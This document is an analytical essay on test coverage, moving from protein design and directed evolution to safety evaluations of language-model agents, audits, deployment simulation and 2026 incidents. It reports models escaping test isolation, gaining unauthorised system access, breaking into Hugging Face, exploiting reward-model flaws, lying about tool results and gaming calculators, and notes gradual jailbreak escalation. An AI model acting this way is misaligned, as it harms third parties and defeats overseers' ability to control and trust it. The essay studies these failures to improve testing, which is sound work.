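| Aim | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Bind to a floppy stretch of protein | 39 targets, 22 designs each | 34 targets |
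| Lactate dehydrogenase (an enzyme used to make lactic acid) | 20 designs | 14 |
| Carbonic anhydrase (one of the fastest natural enzymes) | 20 designs | 7 |
| Serine hydrolase (an enzyme that splits esters) | 132 designs | about 26 |
| Kemp eliminase (an enzyme for a standard test reaction) | 73 designs | 3 |

The rates are hard to compare. For the enzymes, "worked" means the researchers detected any activity, however weak. The first row counts targets instead of designs. If each of the 34 successful targets had only one working binder, the success rate per design would be 4%, about the same as in the last row. Researchers are also more likely to publish a project that succeeded.

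Even 4% is far better than chance. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random sequence in 10¹¹ binds ATP. The tasks differ, but a designer's model of proteins apparently improves the odds by a factor of billions.

Some of these designs are far from anything in nature. The serine hydrolase has a previously unseen fold, and a program called SCUBA-D produced several unknown arrangements in just 500 attempts. Others are new in a weaker sense. ESM3, a language model trained on proteins, designed a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of the closest known one, but it glows green, like many of its natural relatives.

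Searching further in nature seems to turn up few new folds. Zhang and colleagues describe a comparison of two databases of predicted protein structures. Over 600 million structures from one database contained only one fold missing from the 200 million in the other. This suggests that we have found nearly all of nature's folds, and that there are far fewer of them than there are possible folds. But models trained on known proteins predicted these structures, and such models may miss unfamiliar folds.

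### What planned search leaves out

Designers can only search the dimensions in their model. Minami and colleagues' map, for example, varies the order and direction of the strands, but includes only right-handed connections between parallel strands, the kind usually found in nature. Its 12,348 folds therefore exclude left-handed ones, whether or not they would work.

Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026) report in *Protein engineering* that designed enzymes generally remain less efficient than natural ones. They think closing the gap will probably require designers to account for factors their methods still largely neglect, such as how a protein moves, electrical forces over long distances, and how binding at one site affects another. Evolution doesn't require a theory of these factors, because a mutation that improves an enzyme's movements, for example, can spread whether or not anyone understands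 them.

Some designed enzymes are exceptions. The best serine hydrolase in Zhang and colleagues' review has a catalytic efficiency of 220,000 per molar per second, above the median of 125,000 for natural enzymes. The best of the Kemp eliminases reached about 12,700.

Planned search also tends to reuse familiar solutions. Even Top7 was designed by a program that assembled its new structure from fragments of natural proteins. Models trained on natural sequences have a similar tendency, because their data overrepresent proteins that come from well-studied organisms or are easy to test. Zhang and colleagues warn that this pushes the models towards common patterns.

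One of the field's standard benchmarks may reinforce the habit. A program receives the backbone of a natural protein and is scored on how much of the natural sequence it recovers. ProteinMPNN, a widely used program, scored 52.4%, compared with 32.9% for an older method. But many sequences can fold into the same shape, so a program that found an equally good alternative would score lower.

Laboratories that use the same model share its mistakes. In a common procedure, one program draws a backbone, ProteinMPNN chooses the sequence, and the structure predictor AlphaFold2 checks whether the sequence should fold as intended. Minami and colleagues ran AlphaFold2 on the sequences of their eight proteins and let it use only structures known before May 2009 as references, when few designed ones were available. It consistently predicted the folds of four. A laboratory that used this check as a filter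 might have discarded the other four, although they all fold. Other laboratories using the same filter might have made the same mistake, and their agreement would have looked like independent evidence that the designs fail.

Eight proteins are too few to show exactly why AlphaFold2 fails. Novelty alone doesn't explain it, because two of the four proteins it failed on had folds that occur in nature, though rarely. The other two had folds that are absent from nature.

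### Evolution with a chosen goal

In directed evolution, researchers make random changes to a protein, test the variants and use the best one as the parent of the next round. The method can produce enzymes for reactions that no known organism carries out, and Ai and colleagues mention some reactions that were unknown even to chemists. Such enzymes were not necessarily hard for evolution to reach. In Bostrom and Sandberg's terms, the goal has changed, and a protein that no organism needed may be only a few mutations away from one that already exists.

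Directed evolution still searches mostly locally. Johnston, Fannjiang and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering*, describe it as a greedy uphill walk that usually starts each round from a single parent, whereas natural evolution works with whole populations. One reason is that laboratories can often measure only hundreds of enzyme variants a month. Currin and colleagues calculate that a protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants with one change and about 16 million with two. At 500 a month, testing all the single changes would take almost a year, and testing all the pairs would take about 2,700 years.

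Researchers have more freedom than nature. They can raise the mutation rate, combine pieces of different proteins, and keep a poor variant because it might lead to a better one. But they need a starting protein with some measurable activity, and many projects fail for lack of one. They also have to be careful about what they measure because, as the field's adage goes, "you get what you screen for". In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman repeatedly transferred a virus's RNA between test tubes that contained the enzyme for copying it. Only copying speed mattered in the tubes, so the RNA evolved into a shorter molecule that multiplied 15 times faster than its ancestor.

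Design and directed evolution work well together. A designer can provide a starting protein that no series of small improvements would have reached, and random mutation can then improve it in ways the designer's model doesn't cover. Johnston and colleagues note that even the best designs benefit from directed evolution.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies both kinds of search to computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which programs to keep and build on. A language model can make coordinated changes to many lines at once, which random mutation would almost never do, so the search can cross gaps where every partial change would break the program. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications,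 one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. ShinkaEvolve, a later system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, also rejects proposals that are too similar to programs it already has.

How far selection can correct a model's mistakes depends on the evaluator. A computer can check exactly whether a method of multiplying matrices gives the right answer, so a language model's errors about matrices do little harm. By contrast, EvoPro, a program described by Ai and colleagues that evolves proteins to bind to a target, predicts each candidate's structure with AlphaFold2 and selects according to AlphaFold2's own confidence. If AlphaFold2 wrongly gives a kind of protein low confidence, running more generations will not bring it back. Ai and colleagues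 add that such confidence scores are imperfect guides to laboratory success and do not correlate with how strongly a protein binds.

### Two sets of tests with the same blind spot

Natural selection can miss an excellent design because the steps towards it are harmful, while a planner can miss one that is a single mutation away because her model omits whatever makes it good. The delivery robot's engineers can therefore benefit from using both kinds of search. A covering array of strength three is certain to include the slide off the kerb, which the evolutionary algorithm tends to discard. The algorithm might find a collision that needs exact settings of seven parameters, provided each setting brings the robot a little closer to someone. An array of a few thousand runs would probably miss that collision.

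Neither method will find a failure that involves dogs on long leads, because the engineers gave both the same twelve parameters, which don't cover that case. People chose the simulator, the parameters and the score, so the evolved tests still depend on human assumptions, even if they look strange.

Suppose the robot has 100 faults, of which the engineers' tests miss 20 and the evolved tests miss 30. If the misses were independent, both sets would miss only 20% of 30%, or six faults. But suppose 15 of the faults involve something missing from the simulator, so both sets miss them. Of the other 85, the engineers' tests miss five and the evolved tests miss 15, so if those misses are independent, both sets miss about one. Adding the evolved tests then reduces the number of undetected faults from 20 to about 16, not to six. Knight and Leveson found the same problem in separately written versions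 of a program, which failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The results themselves won't reveal the problem. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. Testers can do the same with faults:

total faults ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Here the engineers' tests find 80 faults, the evolved tests find 70, and about 66 appear in both sets. The estimated total is 80 × 70/66, or about 85. Together the two sets find 84 faults, so the engineers would conclude that only one is left. The estimate is correct for the faults that the simulator can produce, but the 15 that it can't produce have no effect on the result.

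To find those 15, the engineers have to change something the two sets of tests share. For instance, they could ask people who have never seen the parameter list to write a new one, or run the evolutionary search in a simulator built by another team. Another algorithm with the same twelve parameters would find none of the 15.

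## How well do present tests cover what language models and agents will meet?

The delivery robot's engineers could name twelve parameters and give each one ten settings, but nobody can list the parameters of a conversation, because a language model accepts any text. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing, given a specific input. When a chatbot answers a single question, the input is short enough for a tester to read. But many models now work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a payment system to carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that the abilities that make agents useful also make them harder to evaluate. At each step, an agent's input can include everything that has happened so far.

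### How the space grows with each step

Suppose the delivery company uses a language-model agent to handle complaints. The agent has eight tools for looking up orders, reading the robots' logs, issuing refunds and so on. Each call has three possible outcomes: the expected result, an error, or a surprise, such as a log that contradicts the customer's account. One step can therefore go 24 ways, and a task of n steps has 24ⁿ possible histories. A nine-step task already has more possible histories than the robot had configurations.

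Other dimensions multiply this number. The table starts with a task of ten steps and adds one dimension at a time:

| What varies | Multiplies the total by | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool the agent calls at each step, and the result | 24¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Whether each tool needs a person's approval | 2⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Whether each pause between steps lasts seconds or days | 2⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
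| What a second agent does in ten steps of its own, and the order in which the two agents act | 24¹⁰ × 184,756 | 10³⁸ |

Many of these histories hardly matter, since no sensible agent would look up the same order ten times in a row. But the table leaves out everything the customer might write.

The testers can still use a short checklist of the 576 possible pairs of consecutive steps. A ten-step task contains nine pairs, so 64 tasks might be enough to cover them all. But the agent chooses its own tools, so the testers can't set each step the way the robot's engineers could set all twelve parameters. In a simulation, they control only the results the tools return. If the agent issues a refund straight after a log error once in 10,000 opportunities, the testers may have to create that opportunity thousands of times to see what happens next.

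Short tests can also make long tasks look safer than they are. Suppose the agent has a one-in-10,000 chance at each step of doing something it has no permission to do. If the company tests it on 300 tasks of ten steps each, there is a 74% chance that it never oversteps its permissions. In a single task of 1,000 steps, it has a 9.5% chance of doing so at least once. The company could estimate that risk from the short tests if the risk per step were constant. But if the risk only appears after several hundred steps, perhaps because the agent has lost track of its original instructions, no number of ten-step tests will reveal it.

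### One question or a whole conversation

Conversations have the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic warns that people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they show that the user is looking for vulnerable people.

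Anthropic therefore recommends letting a second model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so that each conversation can take a different course. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This rule is sensible, but it makes scores depend on conversation length. A model with a 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn would fail 2% of one-turn tests and almost 10% of five-turn tests.

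The effect of extra turns also differs between models. Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, tested 15 models from five companies with attacks that used either a single message or several. Single messages succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and longer attacks between 8% and 88%. Higher rates are expected because longer attacks give the attacker more chances. But the models also ranked differently in the two tests, which would happen only by luck if each turn simply gave the attacker the same chance again. This suggests that later turns exploit different weaknesses, so a developer can't estimate the results of a long test by scaling up those of a short one.

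Testers can also overlook a dimension, such as question format, because it belongs to the test rather than the user. According to Ryan, Anthropic found that results can change when questions are multiple-choice instead of open-ended, or when the answer options are reordered. A test that always uses one format covers only one setting of that dimension.

A test with a wide range of questions is little help if it measures the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals, but it would fail people who need support. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

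A written code of conduct can serve as a checklist for tests. OpenAI has published a set of test prompts based on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The prompts cover every part of the document that concerns text-only conversations, but OpenAI calls this a "zoomed-out, low-resolution view" because there are few prompts for so much material. Most are simple, everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model. OpenAI tests agents separately. The prompt set covers its whole checklist thinly, as the sweep of the robot's settings did, but it uses ordinary situations instead of impossible ones.

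### Coverage measures for agents

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five coverage measures for agents: tools, decision paths, states, boundary cases and underlying models. For the complaints agent, testers would check which of the eight tools the tests used, which sequences of decisions the agent made, and which states it encountered, such as an already refunded order. They would also test limits, such as a refund for exactly the maximum amount, and try the agent with different language models.

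Tools are the easiest of these to count, but tool coverage is perhaps also the easiest to overrate. If a tool counts as covered after one call, a single task that uses all eight tools scores 100%. The refund tool might work correctly in that task and still issue the same refund twice when the agent retries after an error. Measuring coverage of paths and states comes closer to capturing such failures, but their number grows so fast that testers have to decide which histories to treat as equivalent.

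AgentAssay is designed mainly to detect whether a change has made an agent worse. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that routes 93% of customer requests correctly on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the supplier has updated the language model. An agent may respond differently each time it receives the same task, so AgentAssay repeats each test. It then reports a pass, a failure or an inconclusive result. If the result is inconclusive, the testers need more runs.

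Those runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per complex run, one check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. To claim that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a company needs 30,000 runs without a failure, by the rule of three. At the same prices, that would cost $150,000 to $450,000 for one kind of task, and the company would have to repeat the runs after each update.

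AgentAssay reduces the cost partly by comparing how the agent behaves, including which tools it uses, instead of recording only whether it succeeds. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this detected 86% of changes in behaviour, while pass-or-fail testing detected none. The comparison can show that an agent has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. The tasks were also fairly cheap, as 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each.

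Testers can also avoid some new runs by analysing recordings of earlier ones. This works well for finding out which tools and paths an agent has already used, but it can't show what the agent would do on a path that appears in no recording.

### Mapping temptations and roles

Engineers who test computer chips and self-driving cars often use a method called coverage-driven verification. They choose dimensions, such as rain and slope for a car, and divide them into buckets. They generate random tests for each bucket, look for gaps and failures, use the results to improve the buckets, and repeat. The same method could help test alignment, meaning whether an AI system acts as its developers and users intend. The dimensions would then describe situations in which an agent might behave badly: what temptation it faces, what role it has, what information it has, what complicates the decision, how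 much harm it could do and which principle is at stake.

If each of these six dimensions has four values, there are 4,096 combinations. Testing each combination 400 times would take about 1.6 million runs. Covering every pair of values 400 times would take only 6,400 runs, because each run includes one pair of values for each of the 15 pairs of dimensions. The testers set everything else at random, so the tests in one bucket still differ.

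Here are three buckets that the testers of the complaints agent might look at partway through, with invented results:

| Temptation | Role | Runs so far | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the company money | Deciding on refunds | 400 | 2 |
| Making its own work look good | Writing the weekly report | 400 | 18 |
| Avoiding replacement | Testing a newer agent | 40 | 0 |

The last bucket has no failures, but with only 40 runs the true failure rate could be as high as 7%. The testers know less about it than about either of the others. In the second bucket, they might find that 16 of the 18 failures occurred when nobody could check the figures in the report. They would then add whether anyone can check the figures as a seventh dimension and look for the same problem in other roles.

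This process gives the testers an average score and can also help them decide where to restrict the agent, where to collect training data and where to test next. But the first list comes from the testers' imagination, and the process mainly refines the areas where they have already found failures. The testers added a useful seventh dimension here because the random settings happened to include reports that nobody could check. If every simulated report had gone to a careful accountant, they would have had no reason to add it.

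The method is also much harder to apply to long tasks. An agent that runs a business for a year would encounter new dimensions as well as more states, and a single simulated year might involve thousands of steps. Failures would be harder to define too. A good manager keeps some plans confidential and chooses when to announce bad news, so testers would need a way to tell ordinary discretion from deception.

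A failure rate of 0.5% is informative if dangerous situations occur by chance, as a wet slope does, but less so if an adversary seeks them out. Someone who wants the agent to pay a fraudulent refund will look for the one message in 200 that works and send it repeatedly, so the failure rate in that bucket would be a poor predictor of the number of fraudulent refunds. The same problem arises if the model is trying to deceive the testers. Coverage-driven verification is therefore better suited to finding where a mostly well-behaved model makes mistakes than to catching one that hides its intentions.

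### Models that audit other models

People can write only a limited number of scenarios, so developers increasingly use one language model to test another. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. People wrote about 1,150 scenario descriptions, and Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions from them. In each session, an investigator model tried to draw out bad behaviour in the tested model, and a third model judged the result.

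The audit is a directed search because the investigator can write the tested model's instructions, play the user, invent the results of tool calls, and go back to an earlier point in a conversation to try something else. One session may include dozens of conversations.

The investigator can even write part of the tested model's replies. This lets it create a history that the model would rarely produce by itself, such as one in which the model has already lied, and see how the model continues. This helps with the problem that testers can't control an agent's choices. But a failure that follows an invented lie may never happen in use if the model would not have told that lie.

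Anthropic's earlier audits had relied on simulation. For Mythos Preview, it added real computers in a closed environment, including a graphical desktop and a programming tool. Some sessions included copies of Anthropic's own code. These additions let the audit cover situations that an investigator would have struggled to reproduce with invented text alone.

The number of sessions is a poor guide to how much the audit covered. If a behaviour never appeared in 2,300 independent sessions, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.13% on its rate. If the outcome depends mainly on the scenario, the effective sample is about 1,150 and the bound doubles. Neither bound applies to real use, because people chose the scenarios to cause problems and the investigator tried to make those problems worse.

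Anthropic has also released two auditing tools. Petri takes human-written scenarios and checks each conversation for many kinds of bad behaviour. Bloom starts from one kind of behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Anthropic published Bloom results for four behaviours: sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and bias in a model's own favour. *Three Behavioral Evals on Claude's Medical Safety* notes that medical safety was not among them and presents three medical tests built along the same lines, including one of whether Claude gives patients specific doses. It reports that the model's disclaimers weakened over long conversations. Generating scenarios automatically makes it easy to test a behaviour thoroughly, but someone has to think of that behaviour first.

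Researchers can find out how much an audit misses by planting a problem and seeing whether auditors find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes such an experiment by two Anthropic teams in 2025. They taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that the training had not rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could exchange messages with the model but had no access to its training data or internal workings, did not.

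The result is encouraging, but all four teams investigated the same planted objective, which people chose because they understood it, so it does not show that audits find three-quarters of problems. The faults that Hawkins and Alexander planted in their simulated car had the same limitation. An investigator model that only converses with its target is also closer to the fourth team's position than to that of the other three.

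When an investigator provokes a failure, the judge still has to recognise it. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that AI judges can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own company. A judge might approve an answer because of its safety warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. If the investigator, the judge and the tested model were all trained on similar data, they may share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. Anthropic recommends comparing the judges' verdicts with human experts' verdicts. This can reveal the judge's mistakes in the conversations the experts read, but it doesn't show which conversations the investigator did not try.

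### Three kinds of evidence

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial auditing. These roughly match checklist coverage, usage coverage and directed search.

According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare generations of models, detect whether a new model has become worse, and check whether repairs have worked. The tests must stay much the same to allow these comparisons, which limits what they can cover. Tests written for a chatbot will give comparable scores for a successor that can also browse the web, but they won't measure browsing. If OpenAI adds browsing tests, the new total is no longer comparable with the old one. A developer can report the old and new tests separately, but the old score then covers a shrinking part of what the model does.

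Observation starts from what people ask and what the model does. Besides watching models during training and internal use, OpenAI simulates deployment before release. These methods don't require anyone to list the dimensions in advance, and of the three approaches, only observation can estimate how often a problem occurs. But monitoring reveals a problem only after it has happened, and past use is a poor guide to a model that can do new things.

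In adversarial auditing, AI agents search for violations that neither fixed tests nor ordinary use would reveal. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and that they don't show how often a problem would occur in use. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be well behaved, or the auditor may have stopped searching too soon.

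OpenAI argues that the three methods together provide stronger evidence than any one of them, which is true if they miss different things. A fixed test can show that an old problem has not returned, while an audit looks for new ones. But the same company chooses the tests, decides what to monitor and instructs the auditors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a plan for staff from Transluce, a research organisation, to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing one part of this work. They will assess the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat the scoring system. Outside reviewers can suggest dimensions to test that nobody inside had thought of, although Transluce will start with the evaluations OpenAI already has.

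### What the incidents of 2026 reveal about testing

Several incidents in 2026 show which dimensions earlier tests had left out or held fixed. In one, the missing dimension was time, because OpenAI had developed a model to work by itself for very long periods. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as admitting that, during limited internal use, it observed unwanted behaviour that its "existing deployment evaluations had not captured". OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, and the model was also persistent in trying to get past the limits of its closed environment.

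OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It concluded that evaluations should match real use in both the kinds of tasks and their length. It also reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it improved its monitoring and training at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the tests contributed. Tests based on incidents also cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

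*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but an outside company's test environment was set up incorrectly. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier reports on its models, so earlier tests had found them, but this did not prevent the harm once models with these faults had a live connection.

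The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. Better isolation would not have been enough, because internet access was part of the test. In all four cases the models were running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often the released versions would do the same.

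Another incident involved many agents at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. A test of one agent leaves out what other agents are doing at the same time, just as no configuration of the delivery robot included two hundred robots calling the same operator.

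A better coverage map might have helped with the long-running model, since task length is an obvious dimension once someone asks about it. It is less clear whether one would have helped in the other cases. The models in Anthropic's three cases, for example, were supposed to be isolated. Testers who believed this would probably have recorded isolation as a fixed condition, as the robot's engineers do when they exclude ice from its operational design domain. A parameter with only one setting adds nothing to the checklist, so the map could have been complete and still have left out the connection. The faulty condition was also in the test environment, which testers are used to treating as apparatus rather than as something to test.

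Even if the map includes the right dimension, testers still have to test it safely. Ryan reports that Anthropic has temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, and now uses real-time monitoring for the web-search tests that still need access. These changes make testing safer, but they also mean fewer tests of how models behave with a live connection, which many agents will have when deployed.

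## Can a simulation stand in for deployment?

Testing an agent on live systems can do harm, so developers would like to learn from a simulation how it will behave in use. But even if the agent passes every simulated test, the result can mislead them in two ways. The first is a sampling gap. The delivery robot's simulator can produce a trillion configurations, but the engineers had time to test only a million. More runs would narrow this gap. The second is a representation gap, which more runs cannot narrow. The simulator has no way to produce a dog on a long lead, so the robot is never tested on one.

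The robot's engineers built their simulator by hand, so they can at least look up what it represents. Some newer driving simulators instead use generative world models, which are neural networks that produce images or traffic in response to the car's actions, often from a written description of the scene. These may narrow the representation gap, because the training video, if there is enough of it, probably includes things nobody thought to list, such as dogs on leads. But testers can't be sure that they got the scene they asked for, or that a simulated crash could happen on a real road.

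### Which simulated crashes count?

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose checking generated events before anyone calculates coverage. They distinguish the conditions that testers requested, the conditions that the simulator realised, and the conditions that appeared in at least one valid run. A valid run is plausible, isn't a repeat of an earlier one and doesn't owe its outcome to a simulator error. The main score is then

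valid coverage = requested conditions with a valid run / all requested conditions

Suppose the robot's engineers request 100 combinations of dogs, leads and weather. The simulator produces 80 of them, but in 20 of those the leads pass through lamp posts, so valid coverage is 60%. The other 40 combinations show the engineers part of the representation gap, but they don't reveal conditions that nobody requested.

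Cui and colleagues count a collision with a driver who plausibly fails to give way as a failure of the car's software, but not an emergency stop where the simulator's map breaks off. If testers ask for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get daytime traffic without pedestrians, the run doesn't count towards their request.

This sorting can remove most of the apparent evidence. Of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator, Cui and colleagues classified 690 (57%) as artefacts. Another 230 were valid failures and 299 were valid close calls. They then compared ways of choosing 100 of these events for a test set:

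| Choose events by | Valid failures | Artefacts | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | 17 | 58 | 24% |
| Risk alone | 100 | 0 | 9% |
| WM-Cov's combined score | 99 | 0 | 23% |

WM-Cov's score penalises events labelled as artefacts, and the comparison uses the same labels, so its perfect record on artefacts is less impressive than it looks. The first row is more informative, because it shows that a tester who maximised coverage would have filled more than half of the test set with events that give no information about the car. The labels also need some caution, since two rounds of labelling agreed exactly on only 41% of the 141 events checked. Most of the disagreements were about duplicates, and the two rounds agreed on every artefact.

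Cui and colleagues also tried a simulator that generates camera images with a neural network. Of their 360 requests, 304 produced a complete run. Five-second scenes were complete 97% of the time, but 7.5-second scenes only 72%. In one group of 15 longer scenes, the driving software never responded, yet counting requests as tests would include all 15. The number of valid runs may also be lower than 304, since the experiment did not establish that the images were realistic.

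### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A chatbot's surroundings consist mostly of text, so a developer can copy them instead of generating them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message (its prefix) and delete the rest.
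2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind, and use the share of replies that fail as a forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

This method uses prompts that people actually sent, much as the robot's engineers replayed delivery logs, whereas developers usually choose safety prompts for their difficulty.

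Williams, Sheahan and colleagues evaluated simulated deployment in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or advice on self-harm, and nine concerned conduct, such as lying about a tool's results.

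The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The researchers therefore couldn't have fitted the April forecasts to the results, but these forecasts came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release the model.

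### How good were the forecasts?

The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, the typical forecast would have been about 15 or about 7.

Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across the three newer releases, the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

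Extremist content accounts for much of this difference. The difficult prompts never elicited any from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong three times. Without those three cases, the score is nine out of ten against seven out of ten, which could easily be luck. Still, they show a weakness of fixed tests, which can't detect that a new model is worse once every model scores perfectly on them. The real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the replayed conversations at least predicted an increase.

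Forecasting that nothing will change takes much less work than running a simulation. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was closer than this no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. OpenAI reasonably emphasises the large changes, because they matter most for a release decision. But a no-change forecast is bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed, and a developer can't tell beforehand which ones those will be.

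Four of the categories show how much the quality varied:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first forecast is useful because a developer would want to know about a threefold rise in lying about tools before a release. The last forecast, for calculator hacking, is the least accurate. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Deployment Simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast was 21 times too low, while assuming no change would have given a figure about three times too low.

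### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because people say different things to the new model than they said to the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. With the same model and the same conversations, any difference from the real rate has to come from the environment. The whole error is then a product:

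forecast / real rate = (rate with old prefixes / rate with own prefixes) × (rate with own prefixes / real rate)

Suppose a behaviour occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies in deployment, 10 times when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and 8 times when it replays GPT-5.2's. The change of environment halves the rate and the older prefixes cut the remainder by a fifth, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5. In other cases, the two errors can go in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

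Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the live service's software. They have since corrected the mismatch. OpenAI considers it good news that these errors came from the environment, because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

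That conclusion rests on a single case, in which one model replaced a similar one released a few months earlier. A model with new abilities might cause a much larger change in what people ask. Usage seems to shift even without a new model. In many categories, a model's rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than it differed from its successor's, although changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation.

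### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to replay because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files, websites and earlier actions. Letting an unreleased model make those calls on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to detect, so Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the result of each call.

The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The tool simulator had access to the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and a read-only connection to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected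 from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in simulated sessions as in real ones.

This is strong evidence that a simulator can reproduce familiar work, but weaker evidence that it can reproduce unfamiliar work. The simulation is least reliable when the new model does something its predecessor never did, because the record of the original session is then less helpful. For example, if the old agent fixed a bug by editing one file and the new one tries to change the server's settings, the record contains nothing about how the server would respond.

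The next generation of models may also easily recognise a simulation that the last one did not. OpenAI notes that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool results and made-up data.

### Is coverage now a matter of sample size?

Williams and colleagues claim that their method largely reduces the problem of coverage to simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to detect misbehaviour in them. If they are right, developers can increase coverage by using more computing power instead of having people invent new tests. The claim is fairly convincing for common problems in ordinary chats, but much weaker for rare harms, new uses and long interactions.

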